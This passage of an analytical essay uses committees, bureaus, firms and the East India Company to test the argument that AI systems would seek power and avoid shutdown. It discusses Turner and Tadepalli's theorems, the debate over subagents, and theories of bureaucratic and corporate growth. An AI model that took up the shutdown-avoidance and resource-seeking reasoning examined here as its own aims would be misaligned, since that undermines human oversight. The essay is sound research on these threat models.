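Two members with exactly opposite rankings are enough to make the committee stubborn in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. If one of them prefers an outcome to A, the other ranks it below A. This remains true when the same outcomes are exchanged in both rankings, so no such rearrangement will make the committee leave A.

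More options can partly make up for vetoes. A three-member committee would leave A more often than not only if the right branch had at least ten outcomes. With ten, a single agent would go right 91 percent of the time.

Vetoes protect the default, which matters for organizations that already have power. If the committee starts at B, the larger branch, it can move to A only if all three members prefer A, which happens at most one time in eight. It therefore stays at B at least 87.5 percent of the time, more often than a single agent would choose B. An organization with many vetoes should be slow to take on new powers and even slower to give up the ones it has.

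Unity therefore does not determine whether an agent takes the larger branch. A divided committee without vetoes takes it as often as a unified agent does, and a unified agent that always chose A would never take it. The 75 percent figure depends on the members' rankings being random and independent, which those of real colleagues are not. If the members shared one random ranking, the committee would take the larger branch 75 percent of the time with or without vetoes.

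### Whether vetoes survive bargaining

A committee with vetoes has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it prefers neither and keeps the one it has. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that this is not irrational. If one member of a two-person committee wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will add either topping to a plain pizza but will not swap one topping for the other.

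A committee that accepts only changes that leave no member worse off cannot be led in circles, unlike Omohundro's traveler between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Yet no single utility function describes the committee's behavior. Wentworth argued that a unanimous committee with enough members can represent any preferences that do not run in a circle, at least when the number of possibilities is finite. His main real example was financial markets, where traders accept only the trades that suit them. What the market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which cannot be worked out from prices alone.

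A system can avoid wasting resources on circular preferences and still have several goals that it never weighs against one another. This weakens Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems will come to maximize a single utility function.

Wentworth later had second thoughts, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and a co-author argued that members with vetoes have a reason to bargain their way to a single set of preferences. In their example, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They have a mushroom pizza, which both would trade for pepperoni, and offers to exchange it arrive at random. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

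Before any offers arrive, the pair could sign a contract in which each gives up that one veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities correctly, both gain, because they will end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If both vetoes go, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as one agent might. Wentworth and the co-author argue that such contracts remain worthwhile until the group has a single utility function.

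The three members at the fork could also gain from a contract. Suppose they do not yet know their rankings, and each wants the outcome to be as high as possible in his or her own ranking, on average. All three should then agree to drop the veto and choose the outcome with the best total rank, breaking ties by lot. This rule treats the outcomes alike, so the committee would again go right 75 percent of the time. But once the members know their rankings, anyone who ranks A first will want compensation for giving up the veto.

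*Why Not Subagents?* argues informally and acknowledges that bargaining might fail because the members disagree about which offers are likely, care only about the next trade, or cannot agree on how to divide the gains. It also challenges economists, most of whom doubt that real markets behave like a single agent. If they are right, somebody should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts. That may be true, but vetoes can last a long time. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have kept theirs since 1945.

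Either result is a problem for the argument from organizations. If the members bargain successfully, the group becomes a unified agent in the relevant sense, so it no longer shows that power-seeking can occur without unity. If they fail, the group mostly stays with its default. The committee without vetoes is the better example, because it takes the larger branch just as often as a single agent, even when its majorities contradict one another.

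### Objections to counting goals

All these results compare the number of goals that favor each branch, and that number depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for instance, count sheep. Once the agent enters, it can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

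Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but they would then have to accept that there is an easy way to make AI systems safe. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland's states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but defenders who give it must abandon the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The committee has the same problem. If A came in ten trivially different versions, a rule that treated all thirteen outcomes alike would send the committee left 77 percent of the time. The members would probably rank the ten versions next to one another, however, so their rankings would no longer be fully random. If so, the original 75 percent also relied on a judgment that B, C and D differ in ways the members care about. That judgment is often reasonable for real choices, because a ministry with money can build very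 different things, while a closed ministry can build nothing.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals show much about real agents. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it hardly matters that swapping the values of the two outcomes would produce a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make Thorstad more likely to become a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, though they added that this may be difficult.

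In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, so at most they show that those people should use some judgment. People also design organizations, and the founders of a charity do not choose its purpose at random.

Both objections apply to a single agent as much as to a committee, so they don't support the criticism that the theory fails because it assumes a unified mind. If anything, the objection about rearranged goals is slightly weaker for organizations, because people do give them new goals in practice. A takeover gives a company new owners, and an election gives a state a new government, while the staff and procedures stay largely the same. If governments with opposed programs all kept the emergency powers they inherited, this would be some evidence that the powers serve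 many different goals. The evidence would be limited, because political parties' goals are a narrow and very human selection from all possible goals.

### From more options to more power

Even if most goals favor keeping options open, it does not follow that most agents would try to dominate others. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what instrumental rationality alone would lead agents to do if their desires were randomly selected. Gallow found that such agents are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving their own desires. Thorstad's summary of the results adds a bias toward preserving options. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

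A desire for power over others is not on Gallow's list. Conquest can even close off options, because it leaves the conqueror with fewer independent agents to deal with. Thorstad makes a similar point about Turner and colleagues, who prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent could, for example, seek to improve its own position in order to save the whales. The gap between the proven results and the conjecture exists for both unified agents and divided organizations.

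Gallow also warns that some definitions make the thesis true but empty. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends without cost, then of course it is useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results of this kind have consequences, because an agent that values a more powerful position will sometimes accept a risk to reach it. But the results depend on what counts as having more power. Tarsney considers agents that maximize expected utility and have randomly generated goals, and compares the sets of lotteries (probabilities of outcomes) that different positions allow them to choose from:

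- If one position offers everything that another offers and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If it extends the available lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If it merely offers more lotteries, after relabeling the outcomes, it may have no advantage at all.

Tarsney's example of the last case has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second should go up, and one with the opposite preference should go down. Randomly chosen agents therefore split evenly between going up and going down, even though going down offers more choice.

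Unlike Turner and Tadepalli, Tarsney assumes a unified agent, but does not accept the usual argument that every sufficiently optimized agent must be one. The proofs also assume that the agent knows that its goals will not change and that it will keep pursuing them. Such an agent can ignore any option it doesn't want, so additional options never hurt it.

Members of a divided organization often cannot count on new options being used as they would like. Suppose Adams expects Baker and Cole to outvote her on a committee next year. She may prefer that the committee have fewer options, because her colleagues could use the extra ones against her. Similarly, a party that expects to lose the next election has a reason to limit the government's powers before it leaves office. Unified agents face this problem less, which suggests that disunity can sometimes reduce the pull toward power. Adams would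 have less to fear if she had a veto, because the committee could not use a new option without her consent. A committee whose members have vetoes may therefore readily accept powers that do its members no harm, but seldom agree on how to use them.

Turner and Tadepalli's results do not depend on why a process reaches the larger branch. They count a policy as power-seeking if its actions lead to states with high average attainable value. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one outcome and the right branch leads to three. An agent that picks one of the four outcomes at random and then heads for it will go right 75 percent of the time, but not because of the power the right branch offers. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a random destination from turning the steering wheel at random. An organization that tossed a coin at the fork would go right only half the time, and Cohen,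 March and Olsen's organized anarchies may behave more like this.

The committee without vetoes can do better than either. Members who want B, C and D respectively can all vote to go right because that branch is useful for each of their aims, which is instrumental convergence among the members of a group. The board that would accept an extra million dollars is a similar case.

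## Growth driven by the interests of managers and officials

A larger organization usually has more senior posts, better-paid leaders and safer jobs, so members can gain from their organization's growth whatever its official purpose. If enough of them push for growth, the organization may expand without anyone having planned it.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, pointed out that companies tend to reward middle managers with promotions rather than annual bonuses, which creates a bias toward growth because the promotions require new positions. Suppose a manager retires from a team of four who all hope to become managers. The firm can promote one of them and disappoint three. If it instead promotes all four and gives each a team of four, it needs sixteen new juniors, and a unit of five people grows to twenty. This growth can happen because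 each of the four wanted a promotion, even if none of them had an opinion about how large the firm should be. In practice some would quit, so the pressure to grow is weaker than in this example.

Economists have built two well-known theories on this idea, one about government bureaus and the other about corporations.

### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, asked what a bureau would do if its senior officials wanted the largest possible budget. He expanded his answer into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), where he concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsor, the legislature or committee that funds them.

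The model makes these assumptions:

- Officials try to maximize the bureau's total budget.
- The bureau offers a total output for a total budget, and the sponsor can only accept or refuse.
- The bureau knows how much the sponsor values each level of output, but the sponsor cannot see what the output really costs.
- The budget must at least cover the cost of what the bureau has promised.

Suppose the sponsor values *Q* units of output at *aQ* − *bQ*², so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Every unit costs *c*. Let *a* = 100, *b* = 1 and *c* = 60.

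| Output | Value to the sponsor | True cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |

Output is efficient when an extra unit is worth what it costs. An extra unit is worth *a* − 2*bQ* and costs *c*, so the efficient output is (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*), or 20.

The bureau does better by asking for a budget equal to the output's full value to the sponsor, *aQ* − *bQ*². This budget rises with output up to 50 units, but it must also cover the cost, *cQ*, which it does only up to (*a* − *c*)/*b*, or 40 units. The bureau therefore produces 40 units, twice the efficient output, for a budget of 2,400. The last 20 units cost 1,200 and are worth 800 to the sponsor, and this loss of 400 cancels the gain from the first 20.

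The sponsor would prefer to buy 20 units for 1,200, but it does not know it can. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how the bureau exaggerates the cost of every smaller program. If the bureau says that 20 units would cost 1,600, the sponsor has nothing to gain from the smaller program. The bureau produces too many units, but an auditor would not find any waste because it produces all 40 as cheaply as it can.

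The bureau wastes money when the service is cheap to provide. If each unit costs 40, the bureau stops at 50 units, because the sponsor would pay nothing for more. It receives 2,500 for work that should cost 2,000, and its officials have no reason to try to save the extra 500.

Niskanen gave many reasons why officials would want a larger budget, including salary, reputation, power, patronage and an easier time running the bureau. He thought the assumption that officials seek larger budgets would hold fairly well even for those who care little about money and mainly want to make changes in the public interest, because those changes also cost money. This is an argument from instrumental convergence, which Niskanen applied to civil servants decades before anyone applied it to AI.

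The model doesn't help answer the objection that power-seeking requires a unified mind. It assumes that the bureau acts like one person with one aim, and the bureau's ability to outmaneuver its sponsor depends on that assumption. The promotion example is better evidence because the growth comes from several people who want different jobs.

### How much depends on the sponsor

The doubling of output depends heavily on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare objected in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the result holds only if the bureau can practice perfect price discrimination, which means charging the sponsor the full value it places on each unit. Suppose the bureau must instead set one price per unit and let the sponsor choose the quantity. Its best price is then 60, at which the sponsor buys 20 units, for a budget of 1,200. A higher price brings in less money, and a lower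 one doesn't cover the costs. The bureau now produces the efficient amount, even though its head is as ambitious as before.

Legislatures can also bargain. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) works through the possible outcomes and shows that officials who maximize their budgets need not cause overproduction.

Niskanen (1996), who had been a budget official himself, accepted in *A Reassessment* that sponsors are not passive. He also admitted that in 1971 he had assumed, without noticing, that a sponsor who refuses the bureau's offer gets nothing. In practice the fallback is often something like last year's budget. Suppose that in the example a refusal would leave the sponsor with 10 units at their true cost of 600, a net gain of 300. The bureau must then offer the sponsor a net gain of at least 300, and the most it can produce on those terms is 30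 units, for 1,800.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal tested this idea on school districts in Oregon and New York. In districts where the fallback budget was too small to keep the schools running, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher than in districts where it was sufficient. Niskanen called these studies probably the strongest evidence for his general theory. They support his claims about bargaining power better than his claims about motives, because a school board that cared only about its pupils could also use the threat of an inadequate fallback budget.

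### Tests of what officials want

The original model did poorly in direct tests. It implies that total spending on a service will fall when the service becomes more expensive to provide. If the unit cost in the example rises from 60 to 70, the bureau's output drops from 40 to 30 and its budget from 2,400 to 2,100. In *Budget maximizing governmental agencies*, McGuire (1981) compared this prediction, and another about the demand for public employees, with existing research on government activity and found support for neither. Niskanen later read the evidence on spending more favorably, but conceded that it was mixed and could not settle the matter.

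*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals by political scientists and economists of the theory that officials try to maximize their budgets. Its chapters cover officials' careers, votes and political attitudes, public-sector unions, and budgeting in periods of restraint. Campbell and Naulls use officials' own views of their roles and careers to argue that the theory has limits. Kiewiet's chapter, "Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes", cites Thomas Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand accounts for only about half of the growth of the public sector. Ambitious officials could have caused some of the other half, but so could politicians and interest groups, or Borcherding may have underestimated demand.

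Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 only a weak link between American officials' salaries and the size and growth of their bureaus' budgets. Niskanen accepted this and suggested that he had generalized too far from defense. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, whereas many civilian officials can move to another bureau.

Surveys have also failed to find that officials generally want more spending. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, compared the views of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the US federal civil service, with those of the public. Government Executive (2002) reported that the officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two of fifteen programs, the environment and foreign aid. Career officials at the health department wanted less than the public did for health care, child care and AIDS research,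 all of which their own department handled. Officials risk nothing by answering a survey, and the same ones may have argued for every dollar when their own budget was under review. Still, they are the people the theory describes, and their answers did not show the preference it predicts.

Niskanen eventually dropped the assumption that officials maximize their total budget. He adopted Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger's 1974 proposal that officials care about the discretionary budget, the difference between what the bureau receives and the least it could spend on the expected output. In the example, this difference is greatest at 20 units, where the sponsor would pay up to 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. In this version of the model, the bureau doesn't overproduce, but it has 400 to spend on extra staff, equipment and comfortable offices, or on projects that please the politicians who oversee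 it. The original prediction of excessive output holds only for officials whom the economist Anthony Downs called zealots, who are devoted to what the bureau produces, and Niskanen thought that zealots usually lose.

The revised theory still describes officials who seek resources, but it drops much of the earlier claim about expansion. It also holds politicians partly responsible for the waste, though Niskanen admitted that he did not know how to test how much came from them and how much from the bureaus.

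### Officials who prefer smaller offices

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often have little reason to want a large budget. Officials near the top have the most influence over a bureau's policy and the least to gain from expansion, since their pay and position are already secure. They value the work itself, and would rather advise ministers in a small office close to the center of power than manage thousands of clerks. They will therefore engage in what Dunleavy called bureau-shaping, passing routine work to other bodies even if the budget goes with it.

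From 1988 the British government moved much of the routine work of its ministries into separate "Next Steps" agencies, and senior officials mostly went along with it. Budget maximization cannot explain why, but on Dunleavy's theory they had good reason to cooperate, because they lost the tedious part of their jobs and kept the interesting part.

Interviews with officials only partly support the bureau-shaping theory. In *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments. They judged bureau-shaping a significant advance on budget maximization, but found that politicians were mainly responsible for creating the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management, and many of the most senior had always done a lot of it. After the reforms they did more, the opposite of what the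 theory says they wanted. Officials may misremember their motives or present them in a good light, as Marsh and colleagues acknowledge.

Dunleavy later argued that officials' motives vary with the type of agency. *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (Dunleavy, 2019) suggests that top officials may provide too much in some fields, such as defense, and cut budgets too far in others, such as welfare. This would fit the earlier examples quite well. Allison's Air Force resented its shrinking share of military spending, and Niskanen formed his theory while working on defense. Much of a welfare ministry's money, by contrast, goes straight to claimants and does little for the people at the top. The same desire for status could therefore lead officials to enlarge one organization and shrink another, so ambitious members are not enough to make an organization expand.

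### Managers with cash to spare

Jensen's theory concerns what company managers do with free cash flow, which he defined as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, allowing for what investors could earn elsewhere. This money belongs to shareholders, who would like to receive it, but managers have reasons to keep it. Paying it out reduces the resources they control, and they may then have to raise new capital from investors and submit to their scrutiny.

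A company might earn $100 million but have good projects for only $30 million of it. Suppose its managers invest the other $70 million in a new division that returns 6 percent a year, although shareholders could get 10 percent elsewhere at the same risk. The division will bring in $4.2 million a year, which is worth $42 million at a rate of 10 percent. The shareholders have lost $28 million, but the managers now run a larger company.

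Managers may also earn more when their firms grow. Jensen cited work by Kevin Murphy showing that executives' pay rises with the growth of sales. In 1988 Jensen, Murphy and George Baker wrote that researchers had repeatedly found that a firm that is 10 percent larger pays its chief executive about 3 percent more. If that pattern held for a firm that doubled in size, its chief executive's pay would rise by about 23 percent. But it may not hold, because the comparison is mostly between different firms, and large firms may pay more to attract better managers. In that case, a chief executive who bought a rival just to make the firm bigger would not necessarily get the raise.

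Jensen relied mainly on the oil industry for evidence. Oil prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, which gave the companies plenty of cash, while falling consumption left them with excess capacity. They should have shrunk, but they kept exploring, and by one estimate the oil and gas they added in the early 1980s was worth only 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought an office equipment maker, and Jensen counted the industry's diversifying purchases among the least successful of the decade. He acknowledged that bad luck was partly to blame, since the market for minerals collapsed after several companies had bought mines.

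Share prices also suggest that managers' interests can drive growth. When oil companies announced more exploration between 1975 and 1981, their shares tended to fall, whereas shares in industrial firms rose when those firms announced more investment. Investors also welcomed moves that reduced the cash managers controlled. When firms gave shareholders debt in exchange for their stock, committing managers to regular payments that a court could enforce, the stock rose by about 22 percent within two days. Tax savings explain part of that rise.

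Later work on acquisitions is broadly consistent with the theory. *Tobin's q, agency costs and corporate control*, a dissertation from Purdue University, found that some takeovers create value by replacing wasteful managers, while others destroy it because the wasteful managers are the buyers. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz calculated that shareholders of American acquiring firms lost about $240 billion when their companies announced purchases between 1998 and 2001. A few very large losses accounted for the entire total, and buyers in the remaining deals gained overall. Empire-building is therefore real but far from universal, and it does not explain every bad acquisition. The economist Richard Roll argued in 1986 that many buyers overestimate what they can do with the target. A manager who makes that mistake is still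 trying to serve the shareholders.

Jensen's theory has lasted better than Niskanen's. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) calls Jensen's work on agency the cornerstone of modern corporate finance and questions the claim that he recanted in the 2000s. Jensen's theory also comes closer to describing power-seeking itself. He cites a study of twelve large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were maximizing "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes", meaning that they sought resources before deciding how to use them.

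### Whether organizations borrow their members' ambition

In all of these theories, the organization grows because people in it want something. This strengthens the objection that organizations show only the combined effect of human power-seeking. A critic such as Heylighen could accept everything Jensen wrote about oil companies and still expect an AI system to have no interest in building an empire.

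One of Niskanen's public-spirited officials, such as a health official who wants only to cure patients and cares nothing for rank, still has a reason to ask for more money. That reason comes from the task, so an agent without human vanity could have it too. But the official is one person with a fairly steady aim, so the example doesn't show that power-seeking can occur without a unified mind. Such officials are also hard to tell from careerists by their behavior, since both ask for more money.

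Some of Niskanen's best friends were civil servants, and they seemed to him much like people in business. He therefore explained what bureaus do by incentives and constraints rather than by the character of the people who work there. On this view, an organization's structure determines where its members put their energy. That is plausible, but a salary or a promotion is an incentive only for someone who wants it.

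Growth that continues after the members' motives change would be better evidence than growth that continues through ordinary turnover, because a new director inherits the old one's career interests along with the office. Niskanen once proposed paying a bureau's top staff less as its budget rises for the same output. If a bureau adopted that rule and its budget kept growing, pay could hardly be the reason, though rank and reputation still might be. Dunleavy mentions organizations that attract only people who believe in the mission. If these expanded as fast as similar organizations full of careerists, personal ambition would look less important.

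Growth that runs against the members' interests would be even stronger evidence, but it is easy to misread. Two department heads may both wish they didn't have to spend half the year lobbying for money, yet both lobby because whoever stopped would lose money to the other. This is bad for both of them, but their own ambitions and fears fully explain it. The argument requires growth that no member had a personal reason to bring about. An agency that adds 3 percent to last year's budget request out of habit might qualify, but this is not power-seeking, because nobody chose the increase for the sake of power.

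A closer case is the board that voted only on the price and the loan, and so bought a rival that most of its members did not want. The members' wishes do not explain the purchase, but the board chose it by a procedure that responds to reasons. If one of the questions had been whether the company needed to be larger to survive, the board would have sought power against the wishes of most of its members. A critic could still trace the members' judgments back to human motives, but the ambition would no longer be simply theirs. A few documented cases like this would answer the objection better than many examples of executives who wanted a bigger company.

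## How organizations gain control over what they depend on

An organization can have a reason to seek power apart from its members' ambitions. Nearly every organization needs money, supplies, permission or information that outsiders control, and is in trouble if those outsiders withhold them. A hospital and an arms manufacturer have very different purposes, but both do better with reliable suppliers and friendly regulators. Resource dependence theory starts from this observation, and is the closest thing to instrumental convergence in the study of organizations.

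### Power as the reverse of dependence

Resource dependence theory takes its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. He argued in 1962 that one party has power over a second to the extent that the second needs something from the first and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Two parties can have power over each other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. General Motors could not find enough car bodies elsewhere, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors.

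Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the theory its standard form in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The book includes a study in which Israeli managers said how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. The more of its goods a firm sold to the government, the more its managers were willing to sacrifice. To avoid such sacrifices, a firm has to reduce its dependence on others or make them more dependent on it.

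James Thompson had reached similar conclusions in *Organizations in Action* (1967). *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) collects the book's propositions. Thompson thought that an organization tries to protect its "technical core", the part that does its main work, from outside disturbances. He also thought that it seeks power over its suppliers when only a few can provide what it needs, and that it seeks more power in some of its dealings when it faces more constraints in others.

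Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, rewrote part of Thompson's theory in formal logic and checked the proofs by computer. They assume that outside influences make an organization's core work less certain, that the organization has some control over those influences, and that it tries to reduce the uncertainty. It follows that the organization will try to reduce the influences themselves, including constraints such as new laws. The proof holds whatever the organization's purpose, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. But it assumes that an organization can try to do something, which critics of the argument from organizations dispute.

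Pfeffer and Salancik come closer to answering those critics because, like Cyert and March, they saw an organization as a coalition whose members want different things, rather than as one agent. Influence goes to whichever department can deal with the most pressing outside problem, so a company that faces hostile legislation will start listening to its lawyers. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, adds that a dominant department tries to keep its influence and has little reason to tell colleagues that the original problem has gone away. A company could therefore keep pursuing control over some resource even if its members never agreed on a common goal. The lawyers' own interests would partly explain this, but they would have gained that influence because of what the company depended on.

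### From warehouses to legislatures

The simplest protection is a stockpile. A factory that uses 100 tons of steel a week and keeps 800 tons in its yard can survive an eight-week strike at the steelworks, so threatening to stop deliveries for a month gives the steelworks little leverage. The factory has become less dependent without controlling anyone. But large stocks tie up money, and some things an organization depends on, such as a license to operate, can't be stockpiled.

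A long contract secures supplies for years if the supplier stays solvent and the courts enforce the agreement. Thompson expected organizations to use contracts mainly when each side has few alternatives to the other. He also noted that an organization that commits future resources to solve a present problem will find it harder to adapt later.

A merger can bring the source of dependence inside the organization. A furniture maker that buys a sawmill no longer has to bargain over timber, and one that buys a competitor has more bargaining power with every sawmill. If the law forbids both, the furniture maker can buy a hotel chain and depend less on furniture. Pfeffer and Salancik saw all such purchases as ways of managing dependence, regardless of their effect on profits.

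Organizations can also share directors by inviting someone from a bank or major customer to join the board. This gives the new director a say in decisions and is meant to give them a stake in the organization's survival. The sociologist Philip Selznick described this tactic, called cooptation, in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency that gave local interests a voice in its programs in return for their support.

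The evidence on directors is weaker than the theory's supporters once thought. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that how often competitors shared directors varied with the number of firms in an industry, but American law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. Davis and Cobb trace the apparent pattern to broad statistical categories, such as one that grouped the drug company Merck with DuPont and the cosmetics company Avon. The textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* reports that in the 1990s fewer than 5 percent of large corporations had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board. Such a director would learn too much about the company's position before the next price negotiation.

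When an organization cannot get around a constraint, it may try to have the law changed. Davis and Cobb describe a Michigan real estate company that faced an unwanted takeover and persuaded the state legislature to block it, which also saved the managers' jobs. In 2009 Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied American companies that had lobbied for a temporary tax cut on profits earned abroad, and estimated that the companies saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That figure comes from a successful campaign, however. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage, as one would expect when a change can be vetoed at several points, so lobbying may do more to preserve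 power than to extend it.

Resource dependence theory predicts that organizations will choose the least constraining method of control that works, rather than seek as much control as possible, because each method takes away some of their own freedom. For example, a firm that can find a second supplier has no reason to acquire the first.

### Do firms buy what they depend on?

In 1972 Pfeffer tested the theory on 854 large mergers that American companies completed between 1948 and 1969. He sorted the companies into broad manufacturing industries. For each industry, he worked out how its trade in 1947 was divided among the others, and compared this with how its later mergers were divided. If dependence leads to mergers, an industry that did much of its trade with chemical companies should also have made many of its mergers with them.

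The two patterns did match. According to *Finkelstein 1997*, a set of online notes on a later replication (snowclearing, 2019), the correlations for individual industries apparently ranged from 0.31 to 0.97. Squaring these figures shows that trade can statistically account for about 10 to 94 percent of the variation in mergers, depending on the industry.

*Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence* (Finkelstein 1997) replicated Pfeffer's study and found nearly the same correlations with his methods, but a much smaller effect with better ones. One problem was that Pfeffer had counted mergers within an industry. Firms in a category as broad as chemicals both trade and merge with one another, so including them makes the link between trade and mergers look stronger. According to snowclearing's notes, the exaggeration was a factor of 2.5 with 20 industries and more than 3 with 51.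 The effect remained statistically significant, but trade explained only a small part of the pattern of mergers. Nienhüser counts the replication as a confirmation, but it confirmed only the direction of the effect, not its size.

Even a strong correlation would not show why firms buy their trading partners. Economists who study the costs of doing business would also expect these purchases, because a single company spends less on haggling and on guarding against being cheated. *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* argues that power is the better explanation because most acquisitions fail to improve performance. But mergers would also disappoint if managers were building empires, as Jensen argues, or if buyers were too optimistic, as Roll argues.

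Better evidence comes from what firms do when one method of gaining control becomes harder. Drees and Heugens combined 147 studies in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* and found that dependence is associated with shared directors, alliances, joint ventures and mergers. Firms with these arrangements tended to have more autonomy, and firms with more autonomy tended to perform better. When American merger rules became stricter, firms turned to alliances and joint ventures instead. This suggests that they wanted something both methods provide. The switch is harder to explain as habit or imitation, though Drexler might answer that a plant also grows around an obstacle.

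Researchers have cited the theory far more often than they have tested it. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined 1,772 articles in leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book. Of these, 88 tested its claims and 1,442 mentioned it without engaging with it. The tests mostly supported the theory, though the results on boards of directors were mixed.

Control can also be less useful than the theory suggests. Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that manufacturers performed worse when their suppliers were the more dependent party. Attempts to gain control can also provoke resistance. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* predicted that when advertising agencies merged, the clients they shared would withdraw, and found that the mergers set off reactions from these clients.

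### Bureaus that built their own support

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, describes how some American government bureaus gained control over policy even though they could not buy the legislature that funded them or give it a seat on a board. Carpenter compared the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior between 1862 and 1928. By autonomy he meant that a bureau could follow its own preferences even when politicians would have chosen otherwise, because stopping it would have left them worse off.

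The successful bureaus built a reputation, among groups that had little else in common, for doing something valuable that nobody else could do. The Post Office began experimenting with free mail delivery to farms in 1896. Farmers who had the service wanted to keep it, and their neighbors wanted it too, so members of Congress soon found it hard to oppose. The department later added savings accounts, which bankers opposed, and a parcel service, which private express companies opposed.

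Gifford Pinchot, the head of the Forest Service in the Department of Agriculture, courted scientists, newspapers, women's clubs and many western ranchers. In 1905 Congress moved the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to Agriculture. In 1907 Congress voted to stop the president from creating new reserves in six western states. Before signing the bill, President Theodore Roosevelt set aside about 16 million acres, using maps that Pinchot's staff had rushed to prepare.

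Interior also had wide responsibilities, but it had a weaker reputation for expertise and a narrower set of allies, and Carpenter found that it could rarely set policy in this way. All three departments needed Congress, so that need alone was not enough to make a bureau powerful.

Pinchot is a good example of seeking power for the sake of a goal, because he wanted authority over forests in order to conserve them. He is a weaker example of power-seeking without unity. Carpenter's successful bureaus had long-serving leaders and staff who shared an outlook, so they were more unified than the government around them. Pinchot did benefit from the division between Congress and the president, but it did not protect him for long. President Taft dismissed him in 1910 for publicly attacking the secretary of the interior, though the Forest Service kept control of the forests.

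### The East India Company

The English East India Company was less unified than Pinchot's bureau and gained far more power. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and granted it a monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Shareholders elected the directors in London, who sent orders to trading posts in Asia on ships that usually took about six months to arrive.

The Company depended on Indian rulers for permission to trade, on weavers for cloth, and on silver to pay for it, because Indian customers wanted few English goods. It tried most of the methods that Pfeffer and Salancik later described. It bought cloth between sailings and stored it in warehouses, and it paid merchants in advance to secure the weavers' output. In 1753 its officers in Bengal replaced those merchants with paid agents. In 1730 the Company paid the British government £200,000 and accepted lower interest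 on its loans to the state in return for a longer monopoly.

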